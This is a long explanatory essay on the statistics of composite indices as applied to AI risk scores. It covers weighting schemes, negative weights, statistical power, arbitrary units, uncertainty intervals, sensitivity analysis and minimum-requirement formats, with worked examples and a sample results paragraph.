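Economists who run experiments often combine several outcomes into one index, and most don't report the weights. Fedchenko (2026) works out those weights in *Summary Indices in Treatment Effect Estimation*. The effect on such an index is a weighted sum of the effects on its components, whether it is estimated by a simple comparison of two groups, ordinary regression, or most other standard methods of estimating causal effects.

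One popular index, which Kling, Liebman and Katz introduced in 2007, is the plain average of K standardised components. Each component has weight 1/K, so the effect on the index is the average of the component effects. Another, from Anderson (2008), uses the inverse of the components' covariance matrix to give less weight to outcomes that correlate closely with others, on the grounds that they add little new information.

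The second method can produce negative weights, so the index can fall even when every benchmark improves. Suppose a broad refusal benchmark correlates at 0.75 with each of two narrower ones, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. The method then gives the broad benchmark a weight of −0.25 and the narrower ones 0.625 each. If a safeguard raises the broad benchmark by 0.6 standard deviations and the narrower ones by 0.1 each, the index changes by −0.15 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = −0.025.

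Fedchenko proves that when the components all reflect one latent quantity, any negative weights go to the components that follow it most closely. Even when no weights are negative, the method can give more weight to components that follow the quantity less closely. In the earlier example of three indicators with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it gives weights of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, whereas the most reliable composite uses 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05.

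Some published indices give negative weights to good outcomes. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) used a ten-component well-being index to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. By Fedchenko's calculation, self-reported happiness has a weight of −0.15 in that index. If deactivation had raised happiness by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, measured well-being would have fallen by 0.15. The labour market index in Carranza and colleagues' (2022) study of young job seekers in Johannesburg has weights of −1.04 on being employed and −3.30 on weekly earnings.

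Even with these numbers, both studies may have reached the right conclusion, because that also depends on the component effects. But a reader who sees only "well-being improved" can't know which mixture of changes the estimate describes. Fedchenko recommends reporting the weights and not using an index if any weight is negative. The hand-picked weights in AI risk scores compare well here, because they are usually positive and often published.

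The paper also advises against dividing the index by its own standard deviation, the denominator in the formula for d, as a final step. In the Facebook study, that step multiplies a plain average of the ten components by 1.41. A treatment that raised every component by 0.10 standard deviations would appear as an effect of 0.14 on the index, larger than its effect on any single component.

Standard software also treats the weights as fixed, although many indices estimate them from the same data. Fedchenko shows that the usual t-test is still valid for the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect on any component. It isn't generally valid for the hypothesis that gains and losses cancel to give a weighted sum of zero, as in the middle row of the table above. The usual confidence intervals also need a correction, though it is small when the effects are small. If the authors set the weights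 in advance, on a scale that doesn't depend on the sample, the intervals don't need this correction because the weights have no sampling error.

Missing data can change the weights without anyone noticing. If an assessor averages whatever indicators are available for each company, a company that skipped the survey gets higher weights on its remaining indicators. A difference between two companies' scores then partly reflects their different weights. Fedchenko suggests estimating each component's effect first, with explicit assumptions about the missing values, and then combining the effects with fixed weights.

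### Detecting a broad shift

The main argument for composites in experiments is that averaging reduces noise. Kuzushima considers two survey questions that measure the same attitude, each with random error of variance σ². If the errors are unrelated, the average of the two answers has an error variance of σ²/2. A less noisy outcome makes a treatment effect easier to detect, and using a single test avoids the extra false alarms that come from running many.

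This matters for AI companies that update their models often, because an update might make a model worse on ten safety tests, but by too little for any one test to detect reliably. Suppose a company compares 500 chatbots with the update and 500 without, on ten indicators that all correlate with each other at 0.3. It can test an equally weighted composite at the 5% level, or it can use a Bonferroni correction, which here means testing each indicator at the 0.5% level to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% or lower.

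| What the update changes | Chance that the composite detects it | Chance that at least one separate test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten indicators, by 0.1 standard deviations | 74% | 53% |
| One indicator, by 0.3 standard deviations | 12% | 97% |

The composite is better at detecting a small change in the same direction everywhere, but much worse at detecting a larger change in one place. Many failures that AI risk assessors worry about are of the second type. For example, an update might leave most refusals intact but weaken refusals of requests about biological weapons.

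Fedchenko's results support this limited case for composites but not the common claim that they generally increase statistical power. He calculated each method's power for eight comparisons from three published studies, treating the estimated effects as the true ones. Separate tests with the Bonferroni correction had the highest power in four comparisons, and the plain average had the highest in the other four. The inverse-covariance index, which some economists have called the most efficient, never had the highest power in these comparisons. It has the highest power in one special case, a randomised experiment with equal standardised effects on all components and equal variances in both groups.

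A company could use both the composite, to detect broad deterioration, and separate tests, to detect specific failures, provided it decides in advance how to divide the allowed rate of false alarms between them. After an alarm, it would still need the component results to find out what had changed.

### Using a score to explain something else

Researchers may also want to use a safety score as a cause instead of an outcome. They might ask whether safer companies have fewer incidents, allowing for the fact that larger companies have more users and more money to spend on safety:

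$$\text{incidents} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{safety} + \gamma \times \text{size} + \varepsilon$$

Researchers cannot observe safety directly, so they use a composite score in its place. Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, prove that no linear index used this way can guarantee that the estimates of β and γ both approach their true values as the sample grows. They call this a near-impossibility theorem.

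The theorem covers reflective indicators that each equal the latent quantity plus unrelated random error, and formative indicators that add up to the latent quantity, even if the researcher lacks some of them. It also assumes that the regression would be correct if the researcher could observe safety, that safety affects incidents, and that the indicators don't completely determine company size.

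The theorem is only a near-impossibility because it has two exceptions. Both estimates can be right if size carries no extra information about safety once the indicators are known. They can also be right if the index tends to be too low for safe companies and too high for unsafe ones, by exactly the right amount. Millimet and Paloyo consider both exceptions unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that one standard deviation of safety prevents 10 incidents a year, that company size has no effect, and that safety and size correlate at 0.5. The researchers' index equals true safety plus random error and has a reliability of 0.65. Even in a very large sample, they would estimate that safety prevents 5.8 incidents and size prevents 2.1. Because the index measures safety imperfectly, the estimate for size picks up some of safety's effect. The researchers might wrongly conclude that large companies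 are better at preventing incidents.

Millimet and Paloyo found this error often in simulated data. They tested whether a second variable, such as size, had an effect when in fact it had none, using tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time. In the worst scenarios, the false positive rate was 81% when the index was an average of standardised indicators and 74% when it was the first principal component. For tests of the index's own effect, the rate was roughly 5 to 7% with the same two methods. An index can therefore be adequate for detecting whether safety matters and still give badly misleading results about the other variables in the regression.

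Their real-data examples give mixed results. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) studied whether people who follow more news are more overconfident about politics. Replacing their media index with each of three others barely changed the result. Without control variables, a one-standard-deviation increase in news exposure raised overconfidence by 0.18 to 0.22 across the four versions.

The other example was much less stable. Millimet and Paloyo related an index of poor community health to the change in the Republican share of the vote between the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections, in 429 congressional districts. They had 20 health measures and controlled for education and income. These are their results for a plain average of standardised measures:

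| Measures in the index | Change in Republican vote share per standard deviation of the index |
|---|---|
| Access to care, social conditions and health behaviour (12) | +2.0 percentage points |
| Health outcomes, such as deaths and mental distress (8) | −1.2 points |
| All 20 | +0.5 points, not statistically significant |

These differences are large relative to the average change in vote share, which was 2.8 points. All three indices use equal weights, so the estimates differ because of the indicators. Across all the models in the study, the choice of indicators mattered more than the weighting method. A more elaborate technique, which uses some health measures to correct for errors in others, did not make the two groups of measures agree.

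The two opposite estimates could both be correct. Poor access to care and high death rates may be different quantities that relate differently to voting, and the data can't establish which of them should be called "community health". Two AI risk indices could disagree in the same way if one used companies' policies and the other used their models' behaviour. Testing alternative weights for either index wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

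Millimet and Paloyo make an exception for scores that define their own subject, such as an official poverty score. Researchers who study the effect of the score itself have no error in measuring it, but they can't present the result as the effect of poverty in a broader sense. Researchers could also avoid choosing weights by putting each indicator into the regression separately. That takes many more observations than indicators, and SaferAI's ratings have 65 criteria for only twelve companies.

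### Arbitrary units

Even a correct estimate of an effect on a score doesn't show how large a change one point represents. In *Arbitrary Metrics in Psychology*, Blanton and Jaccard (2006) raise a concern about researchers using a metric to infer someone's true, absolute standing on a psychological dimension without knowing how scores correspond to positions on it. One of their examples is the Implicit Association Test, which researchers use to infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. A millisecond is a precise unit of time, but researchers can't tell from the unit alone how much prejudice a difference of 100 milliseconds represents.

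They accept that tests with arbitrary units can be perfectly suitable for testing theories. For example, if a theory predicts that a safeguard raises refusals, a score in any unit can show whether it does. The difficulty starts when somebody uses the score to say that a system is "very safe" or that the safeguard made it "much safer".

Refusal rates have the same problem as milliseconds. A rate of 90% clearly describes the replies to a set of test requests, but as a measure of risk it is arbitrary until someone knows what the remaining 10% leads to. Converting the rate to standard deviations doesn't help. A five-point rise is half a standard deviation if the tested chatbots' rates have a standard deviation of ten points, and a full one if they have a standard deviation of five, but the number of extra refusals is the same. In a follow-up article, *Arbitrary Metrics Redux* (2006), Blanton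 and Jaccard point out more generally that standardising a metric does not by itself make it less arbitrary. Showing that a measure is valid doesn't either, since a score could track risk accurately without anyone knowing how much risk a point stands for.

Claims such as "twice the risk" need a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the quantity and equal steps represent equal amounts. Weight in kilograms is on a ratio scale, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water.

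The ratio between two of the Future of Life Institute's grades depends on where the scale starts. Anthropic's 2.66 is about eight times Mistral's 0.33. If the Institute had numbered the grades from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, the scores would have been 3.66 and 1.33, and the ratio would have been about 2.8. The starting point is a convention, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index, so neither ratio measures how much safer one company is than the other.

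The zero on a composite can also be set by convention. If a score scales each indicator from the worst system tested to the best, zero means only that a system came last on every indicator. People sometimes multiply a composite score by an estimate of possible damage to get an "expected loss". With a score like this one, the resulting dollar figure would have no clear meaning.

### Anchoring a score to events

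Assessors can make a score less arbitrary by finding out which meaningful real-world events go with which values. Blanton and Jaccard recommend this in a passage reprinted in *Making Metrics Less Arbitrary*, but warn that "there will always be some guesswork involved".

A simple start is to report the components in natural units. In the chatbot experiment, suppose that 0.5 standard deviations means 5 percentage points more refusals of harmful requests, and 0.25 means 2 percentage points fewer answers to harmless ones. Of a million requests, 10,000 are harmful. If real requests resemble the test requests, the safeguard prevents 500 harmful replies and causes 19,800 needless refusals, about 40 for each harmful reply prevented. A company that considers one harmful reply as bad as 20 needless refusals should therefore reject the safeguard, although the standardised effect of +0.28 would have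 suggested adopting it.

Success rates are another useful anchor. The share of attempts in which an attacker gets harmful help has a true zero, so one rate can meaningfully be called half of another. But the size of a reduction depends on what counts as an attempt. Raising a refusal rate from 80% to 90% halves the success rate of a single request, from 20% to 10%. If an attacker makes five independent requests, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 67% to 41%, a reduction of about 39%.

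Anchoring a whole composite takes records of what happened at different score levels. A company could group its chatbots by score and count the serious complaints about each group. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Average score of the group | Serious complaints per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 55 | 12 |
| 65 | 8 |
| 75 | 6 |
| 85 | 5.5 |

Here a score ten points higher corresponds to 4 fewer complaints per million at the bottom of the scale and 0.5 fewer at the top. A score of 85 is far from twice as good as 55 in one sense and slightly more than twice as good in another, and the company can now specify which sense it means.

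The company needs enough complaints, not just enough conversations. Estimating a complaint rate to within plus or minus 20% takes about 100 complaints, which for the best group means 18 million conversations. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between that group's rate of 5.5 per million and the next group's 6 per million would require about 360 million conversations in each group. The company also has to define complaints the same way for every group and check that people are equally likely to report problems with high-scoring and low-scoring chatbots.

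Financial losses are harder to use than incident counts because a few large losses can dominate the average. If 99 claims cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average claim is about $110,000. Without the large claim, it is $10,000. Two groups of systems with identical risks could have very different average losses just because one group happened to have the large claim.

An anchor also applies only to the kinds of events and systems it was based on. A curve based on complaints about customer service chatbots provides no estimate of the risk of a cyberattack, and extending it to more capable models assumes the relationship stays the same. Catastrophes that have never happened provide no events to anchor to. Assessors can use intermediate results, such as the share of an attack's steps that a model can complete, but they then need a separate argument about how often completing those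 steps would lead to a disaster.

Even a well-estimated curve only compares different chatbots. Training one of them on requests like those in the test could raise its score from 65 to 75 without preventing any complaints. To learn whether the safeguard reduces complaints, the company should count them in both halves of its experiment. Detecting a fall from 8 to 6 per million would take about 27 million conversations in each half, or roughly 14,000 per chatbot. That is realistic for a large provider when the harm is this common.

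## How should a composite risk score be reported with its uncertainty?

The 6-point gap between system A's 56 and system B's 50 depends on errors in the data, choices about how to build the score, and judgements about what matters. The two scores look exact when a table lists them alone, and few published scores come with any account of these uncertainties. A report from KEI, an EU research project on indicators of the knowledge economy, mentions the common criticism that makers of composites present ranks as if they had calculated them under certainty.

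### Errors, choices and values

Errors in the indicators come from sampling, graders and gaps in the data. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the figure that unlimited testing would give. With 200 tasks, the standard error from chance alone is 2.8 points for A's capability score and 3.5 for B's, and differences between task sets or graders would add to that. If a score averages several benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks may matter even more. Gringras's reliability estimate of 0.25 suggests this, though the estimate is very uncertain. More data reduces all these errors, so a confidence interval is a good way to report them.

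Missing data need a separate check, because the usual formulas for sampling error ignore them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI, and fills gaps in the data with estimates based on similar countries. When an audit left the gaps empty instead, most countries' ranks barely changed, but Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved by ten or more places. The team points out that leaving a gap empty also amounts to assuming something, namely that the country would have scored its own average on the missing indicator.

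Construction choices include which indicators to use, how to normalise them and how to combine them. Testing cannot settle, for example, whether the ceiling for exposure should be 10 or 20 million users. Assessors should justify the options they chose and, where reasonable people would still choose differently, recalculate the score with the alternatives and report what changes.

Weights also express values, which people can disagree about even when they agree on the facts. Suppose half of a regulator's advisers want weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other half want to swap the first two. If each component has a standard error of 5 points, the first group finds A riskier by 6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to 14.5. The second group finds B riskier by 12, with an interval from 3.5 to 20.5.

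Reporting one result for each set of weights shows both groups' answers and makes clear that they differ because of the groups' priorities. Pooling the two results, as if the choice of weights were one more random error, would hide this. The pooled gap would be 3 points in B's favour, with an interval from about 19 points in B's favour to 13 in A's, and readers would conclude that nobody can tell the systems apart, even though the first group has a probable answer and the second has a clear one. Even with perfect data, the pooled interval would be 18 points wide because the weights would still differ.

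Two AI indices lower the weights of components with poor data, so their weights mix measurement error with value judgments. Adeleke and colleagues give civil society engagement a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for government policy, and expect to raise it as the data improve. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index also gives less weight to components with incomplete data. Lower weights for noisy indicators make sense if all the indicators reflect one latent quantity. But engagement and policy are different parts of governance, so readers will take the 0.1 to mean that civil society matters little, when it partly reflects poor data. A wider uncertainty interval would report the poor data more clearly.

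### The interval and the switch point

For systems A and B, the interval takes one line of algebra. With independent standard errors of 5 on every component, the variance of the gap is

$$2 \times 5^2 \times (0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2) = 19$$

where the 2 is there because both systems contribute errors. The standard error of the gap is √19 = 4.36, and 6 ± 1.96 × 4.36 gives the interval from −2.5 to 14.5. The data are therefore compatible with B being slightly riskier and with A being much riskier.

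Assuming independent errors often overstates the uncertainty in a comparison. If both systems face the same tasks and graders, an unusually hard task or a lenient grader affects both scores, and part of the error cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' errors on each component, the interval for the gap would run from almost exactly 0 to 12. Assessors should therefore calculate an interval for the gap itself, because readers can't tell from the separate intervals, 50 to 62 for A and 44 to 56 for B, how much of the error the two systems share.

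The effect of the weights is also easy to calculate. If exposure keeps its weight of 0.2 and capability has a weight of w, weak safeguards have 0.8 − w. The gap is then

$$40w - 50(0.8 - w) + 1 = 90w - 39$$

which is zero at w = 0.433. This is the switch point, the weight at which the two systems change places. A table can show the effect of the weights and the measurement error side by side without merging them:

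| Weight on capability | Weight on weak safeguards | A's score minus B's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −12 | −20.5 to −3.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −3 | −11.3 to 5.3 |
| 0.433 | 0.367 | 0 | −8.3 to 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 | −2.5 to 14.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 15 | 5.8 to 24.2 |

Readers who would put a weight above 0.53 on capability can conclude that A scores as riskier, and those who would put it below 0.34 can conclude the opposite. Between those weights the interval includes zero, so readers would need better data to tell which scores as riskier.

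Some analysts go further and draw thousands of random weightings. A common tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive weights that add up to 1 and can treat them all as equally likely or concentrate on a chosen set. Jeong, Schlosser and colleagues (2025), in *How liveable are London's 15-minute neighbourhoods?*, for example, used Dirichlet distributions to test a score for London neighbourhoods. For A and B, the result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the weights:

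| How the analyst draws the weights | Share of draws in which A scores higher |
|---|---|
| Three random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 1 | 45% |
| Every possible weighting equally likely | 49.5% |
| The same, but only weightings that rank capability first and exposure last | 85% |
| Dirichlet draws around 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for capability | about 94% |

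None of these percentages is the probability that A is riskier. The first two rules both seem neutral, yet they give different results. The 49.5% does show that someone with no view about the weights has no reason to rank either system above the other.

For a weighted sum, an analyst can find the extremes without random draws, because they always lie at the corners of the allowed range. If each of the three weights may move by up to 0.1 from its stated value, A's lead ranges from −3 points (weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), which reverses the ranking, to 15 points (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2). The more usual test, which moves each weight by up to 0.05, would miss the reversal because A's lead never falls below 1.5 points.

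Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Suppose a third system, C, scores 50 for capability, 10 for weakness of safeguards and 30 for exposure. C is below A on every component, so A scores as riskier with any positive weights, whether the assessors add the components or multiply them. Measurement error can still cast doubt on this ranking, because the difference between A and C in weakness of safeguards is only 10 points, with an interval from about −4 to 24.

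### The Monte Carlo method

Real composites usually have many components and several doubtful choices at once, so analysts use simulation instead of algebra. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed two linked analyses for composite indicators. Uncertainty analysis finds how far a score or rank varies under defensible choices, and sensitivity analysis finds which choices cause the variation. The procedure has six steps:

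1. Choose the result to study, such as a score, a rank or the gap between two systems.
2. List every uncertain input and give each one a set of options or a distribution. The inputs might be errors in the data, the method for filling gaps, the indicators to include, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation rule.
3. Draw one value for each input at random and recalculate the whole composite.
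4. Repeat this thousands of times and record the result each time.
5. Report the spread of the results, for example the median and the range that contains 95% of them.
6. Calculate how much of that spread comes from each input.

KEI (2005) also begins its guide to robustness analysis with the outputs of interest, then covers which indicators to include and the quality of the data. Paruolo and colleagues call the approach "invasive" because the analyst has to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. The spread therefore doesn't reflect any source the analyst leaves out.

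The last step uses two indices for each input:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Y is the result, X_i is one uncertain input, and X_∼i is all the others. The first-order index, S_i, is the share of the variance of Y that settling X_i would remove, on average. It is the main effect from the test of six well-known indices, applied here to an uncertain input. The total index, T_i, is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst settled every input except X_i. It includes X_i's interactions, which are effects that depend on the values of the other inputs.

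In the simulation, S_i is the correlation between the results of paired runs that share input i and draw every other input afresh. T_i is half the average squared change in the result when the analyst redraws only input i, divided by the variance of the result.

Suppose the assessors of A and B are unsure about two things, whether to add or multiply and which of two sets of weights to use. Every combination is equally likely:

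| | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | A riskier by 6 | B riskier by 3 |
| Multiplying | B riskier by 0.4 | B riskier by 9.4 |

Let Y be 1 if A scores as riskier and 0 if B does. Y is 1 in one of the four combinations of weights and aggregation rule, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Y averages 0.5 over the two rules with the first set of weights and 0 with the second. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index of the weights is 0.0625 ÷ 0.1875 = 1/3. The index of the aggregation rule is also 1/3.

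The total index is 2/3 for both inputs. If the assessors multiply, the choice of weights doesn't affect the order, so the variance of Y is 0. If they add, the weights decide the order, and the variance is 0.25. The average of the two is 0.125, which is two thirds of the overall variance of 0.1875. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

How much each choice contributes to the uncertainty also depends on whether the analyst studies the order of the systems or the size of the gap between them. For the gap, the weights account for 66% of the variance and the aggregation rule for 34%, with almost no interaction. The analyst should therefore study the result that readers will act on. For example, a regulator who inspects whichever system ranks first needs the analysis of the order.

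A simulation that samples the weights along with the other inputs mixes differences in people's values with errors in the data. Analysts can avoid this by running the simulation separately for each set of weights that some group of users would defend.

### Unstable ranks in the middle

Recalculating a published index shows which of its results depend on the builders' choices. The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI produced 47 versions of the ranking. Of these, 42 combined one of seven normalisation methods with one of three sets of weights and either addition or multiplication at the top level. The other five used methods based only on ranks or pairwise comparisons.

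Ranks vary less at the top and bottom than in the middle. Norway is first and South Sudan last throughout their published ranges. On average, the published range spans about 7 places for the first twenty countries, 12 for the middle twenty, and 4 for the last twenty. The builders' choices put China 42nd, near the best rank in its range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa 77th, near the worst in its range of 48th to 79th.

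The middle of the ranking is probably unstable because more countries have similar scores there and many are strong on one part of the index and weak on another. A country that does well on everything stays near the top whatever the weights.

The published ranges are also narrower than the full set of 47 versions would give. They use only the 15 versions that add the components after linear normalisation, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. This excludes the versions that use geometric means, which changed the ranking most in the audit. Adeleke and colleagues argue that the restriction keeps the ranges consistent with the method they chose. That is reasonable for readers who accept adding the components, but readers who don't accept it have no range to use. The team calls the ranges "confidence intervals", although they have no stated probability and cover only construction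 choices and weights, not errors in the data.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Language models proposed scores for six categories, reviewers revised them, and Rost combined them using weights of 15% or 20%. Changing the two largest weights by 5 percentage points barely changed the ranking. Its Spearman correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order, and at most two jurisdictions changed readiness tier.

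An extreme test gave research environment and adaptive capacity 30% each and the other four categories 10% each. The rank correlation was still 0.957, but ten jurisdictions changed tier. Almost every jurisdiction scores highest in those two categories, which average around 50, while the other four average 17 to 38. Extra weight on the two therefore raises nearly every total, and the order changes much less than the scores do. According to the published category scores, the jurisdictions that changed tier rose from "minimally prepared" to "partially prepared". The weights would matter a lot if a law or funding rule depended on the tiers.

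The formula for Spearman's correlation shows why large changes can barely affect it:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of jurisdictions and d is the number of places each one moves. If one of 31 jurisdictions climbs from 19th to 8th and eleven others each drop one place, the squared moves total 121 + 11 = 132 and the correlation is still 0.973. Something close to this happens in Rost's extreme test. The Netherlands scores 65 for research and 70 for adaptive capacity but only 8 for institutional engagement, and the new weights would raise its score from 32 to 47 and its rank from 19th to about 8th.

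A rank correlation also treats all places alike. In a table of nine companies, swapping first and second place lowers the correlation to 0.983, and so does swapping fifth and sixth. The first swap changes the answer for a buyer who only wants the safest company, even though most people would read 0.983 as near-perfect agreement. A report that gives a rank correlation should therefore also list the reversals that would change a decision.

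Changing the weights also can't reveal errors in the scores themselves, which seem to be the larger problem in Rost's index. Across 15 jurisdictions that the models scored at least three times, the standard deviation between runs averaged 4.4 points. The Netherlands' scores ranged from 30.4 to 50.3. The United Kingdom, in first place, leads the European Union, in second, by only 2.25 points.

Rost sensibly advises readers to rely on tiers rather than exact ranks, but tiers have the same problem near their boundaries. France, with 40.45, is "partially prepared", while Austria, with 39.25, is "minimally prepared", because the boundary is 40. Rost also writes that the United States stayed in its tier in every run, although its scores went as low as 38.5, which is below that boundary.

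### Ranking countries without fixed weights

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tortoise's 2023 Global AI Index, which ranks 62 countries on AI capacity using seven criteria weighted from 0.04 (government strategy) to 0.26 (research). When the researchers drew the weights at random and built a new ranking from the results, the United Kingdom fell from 4th to 7th, while the United States and China stayed 1st and 2nd. The United Kingdom stayed 4th when they kept Tortoise's order of importance and randomised only the sizes of the weights.

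Some countries with adjacent ranks swap places after much smaller changes to the weights. Moving 0.01 of the weight from operating environment to infrastructure swaps Canada, in 5th place, with South Korea, in 6th. No one could defend choosing 0.11 over 0.12 for infrastructure, so the index can't support a claim that Canada is ahead.

Campello and colleagues compare countries with a pairwise winning index:

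$$c_{ik} = \frac{C_{ik}}{S}$$

The index is C_ik/S, where S is the number of random weightings and C_ik is the number in which country i scores higher than country k. A value of 1 means the order held in every draw, and a value near 0.5 means it depends on the choice of weights. For A against B, with every weighting equally likely, the index is 0.495. A table of these values for every pair would be more useful than a single rank correlation, because readers could look up the comparison they care about.

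Campello and colleagues' new ranking puts one country above another if the first ranks higher in more than half of the simulation draws. They recommend it as more robust than Tortoise's ranking because it is closer on average to the simulated rankings. That result is nearly guaranteed, since they built the new ranking from those same simulated rankings.

The method also depends on a choice of weights. Random draws that treat all seven criteria alike give each the same average weight, so the new ranking will usually be close to one with equal weights. For A and B, equal weights put B ahead by 1.7 points, and B also scores higher in slightly more than half of the uniform draws. A country that objects to Tortoise's weights could just as well object to equal ones.

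### Scores, profiles and minimum requirements

A report can leave out the total and show only a profile of the component scores, which needs no weights. A's profile is 80, 20 and 50, and B's is 40, 70 and 45, so readers can see that A's problem is capability and B's is safeguards. The totals of 56 and 50 don't show this. But a profile doesn't rank the systems, so a regulator deciding which to inspect first will weigh the components mentally, probably less consistently than a formula would.

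A third format sets minimum requirements that good results elsewhere can't offset, as the gates in Santander's automation protocol do. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* develops this format for software that reads bank statements and invoices. If the software reads a payroll payment of −480,000 as +480,000, nearly every character is right, but the record is badly wrong. The error would barely change an average over all characters or fields.

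The paper proves that any weighted average can hide a critical failure. Suppose the critical component has a weight of 0.3. One system scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else, so its average is 70. Another scores 60 on everything, so its average is 60. The first system has the higher average despite scoring 0 on the critical component. Such a pair of scores exists for any set of positive weights.

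Under the framework, a system is eligible for automatic use only if it meets every requirement:

$$\text{Eligible} = \mathbb{I}\{S \ge \tau\} \times \prod_{g} \mathbb{I}\{U_g \le \eta_g\}$$

S is the composite score and τ is the minimum acceptable score. For each critical type of error g, η_g is the highest acceptable rate and U_g is the upper confidence bound on the system's rate of that error. Each 𝕀 is 1 if the condition in its brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure makes the whole product 0, however high the composite score is. The composite score can still be used to rank the systems that meet all the requirements.

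Using the upper bound means that a system needs enough evidence of safety, not just a good result in a small test. If testers see no errors in n independent trials, the bound with 95% confidence is

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With no harmful replies in 200 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without a harmful reply. If assessors want 95% confidence in five such requirements together, each requirement needs about 4,600 error-free trials. Related trials, such as rewordings of one request, provide less evidence than independent ones, so the required numbers would be higher.

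Suppose a regulator requires a capability score of at most 60 and a safeguard-weakness score of at most 30. With standard errors of 5, the upper bounds are 8.2 points above the estimates. System A meets the safeguard-weakness limit, with an upper bound of 28.2, but exceeds the capability limit. System B meets the capability limit, with an upper bound of 48.2, but exceeds the safeguard-weakness limit. Neither system qualifies, regardless of its composite score.

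| Format | Result for A and B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | A 56, B 50 | Strong safeguards offset high capability without readers noticing |
| Profile | A 80, 20, 50; B 40, 70, 45 | Readers who need a decision have to weigh the components themselves |
| Minimum requirements | A fails on capability, B on safeguards | The limits are value judgements, and good systems can fail for lack of data |

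Someone still has to choose the limits for minimum requirements, and a limit of 30 needs as much justification as a weight of 0.3. Strict statistical requirements also reject many good systems when tests are small. Suppose the limit is a 1% error rate and a system passes by making no errors in 299 trials. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The document framework reduces this problem by allowing a system that fails a requirement to operate if a person checks the critical fields.

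The framework is presented as a theoretical proposal, and its examples are synthetic. Nobody has yet shown that it predicts serious mistakes better than ordinary error rates do. But the proof about averages doesn't depend on such evidence, and it applies directly to AI risk scores. If one kind of failure would be unacceptable on its own, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon, assessors should make avoiding it a requirement rather than average it with other risks.

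### What to report

Assessors who do publish a composite should report enough for readers to check it and to try their own weights. That includes:

- The claim and the intended use, including uses that the score can't support. Pal's warning that a composite only describes each model's profile is a good example, but it should stand next to the number.
- Every component in natural units, with the number of trials behind it. Failed or unusable outputs should stay in the count, because dropping them can make a system look better than it is.
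- The full formula, including normalisation limits, with a reason for each weight and the trade-offs that the weights imply.
- The date on which the assessors fixed the weights, which should be before they saw any results, and a record of later changes.
- An interval for each score and for each gap that readers are likely to compare, with a list of the errors it covers.
- The switch points, meaning the smallest changes in weights that would reverse a comparison or move a system across a threshold, and any other construction choice that would do so.
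- The pairs of systems whose order is the same under all positive weights.

The date matters because an assessor who has already seen the results for A and B can put either one first by setting the capability weight to 0.5 or 0.4, and no reader could detect this from the weights alone.

Most of this can go in an appendix. The gap, its interval and the nearest switch point belong next to the score, because many readers will see nothing else. For systems A and B, a results paragraph could read:

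The assessors scored both systems to decide which one to inspect first. The score does not estimate the probability or severity of harm. System A completed 160 of 200 hazardous tasks, refused 80% of harmful requests and has 5 million users. System B completed 80 of the tasks, refused 30% of the requests and has 4.5 million users. Before testing, the assessors set weights of 0.5 for capability, 0.3 for weak safeguards and 0.2 for exposure, based on what they judged most important to inspect. With these weights, one extra completed task adds as much to the score as 125,000 extra users. A scores 56 and B scores 50. The gap of 6 points has a 95% interval from −2.5 to 14.5, assuming independent standard errors of 5 points on every component, so the tests do not establish which system scores higher. The order also depends on the weights, because A is higher on capability and exposure while B has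 weaker safeguards. With the weight for exposure held at 0.2, B scores higher if the weight for capability is below 0.433. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the gap ranges from −3 to 15 points. Multiplying the components instead of adding them puts B ahead by 0.4 points. The assessors recommend inspecting A for its capability and B for its safeguards, and do not recommend relying on the order of the two scores.
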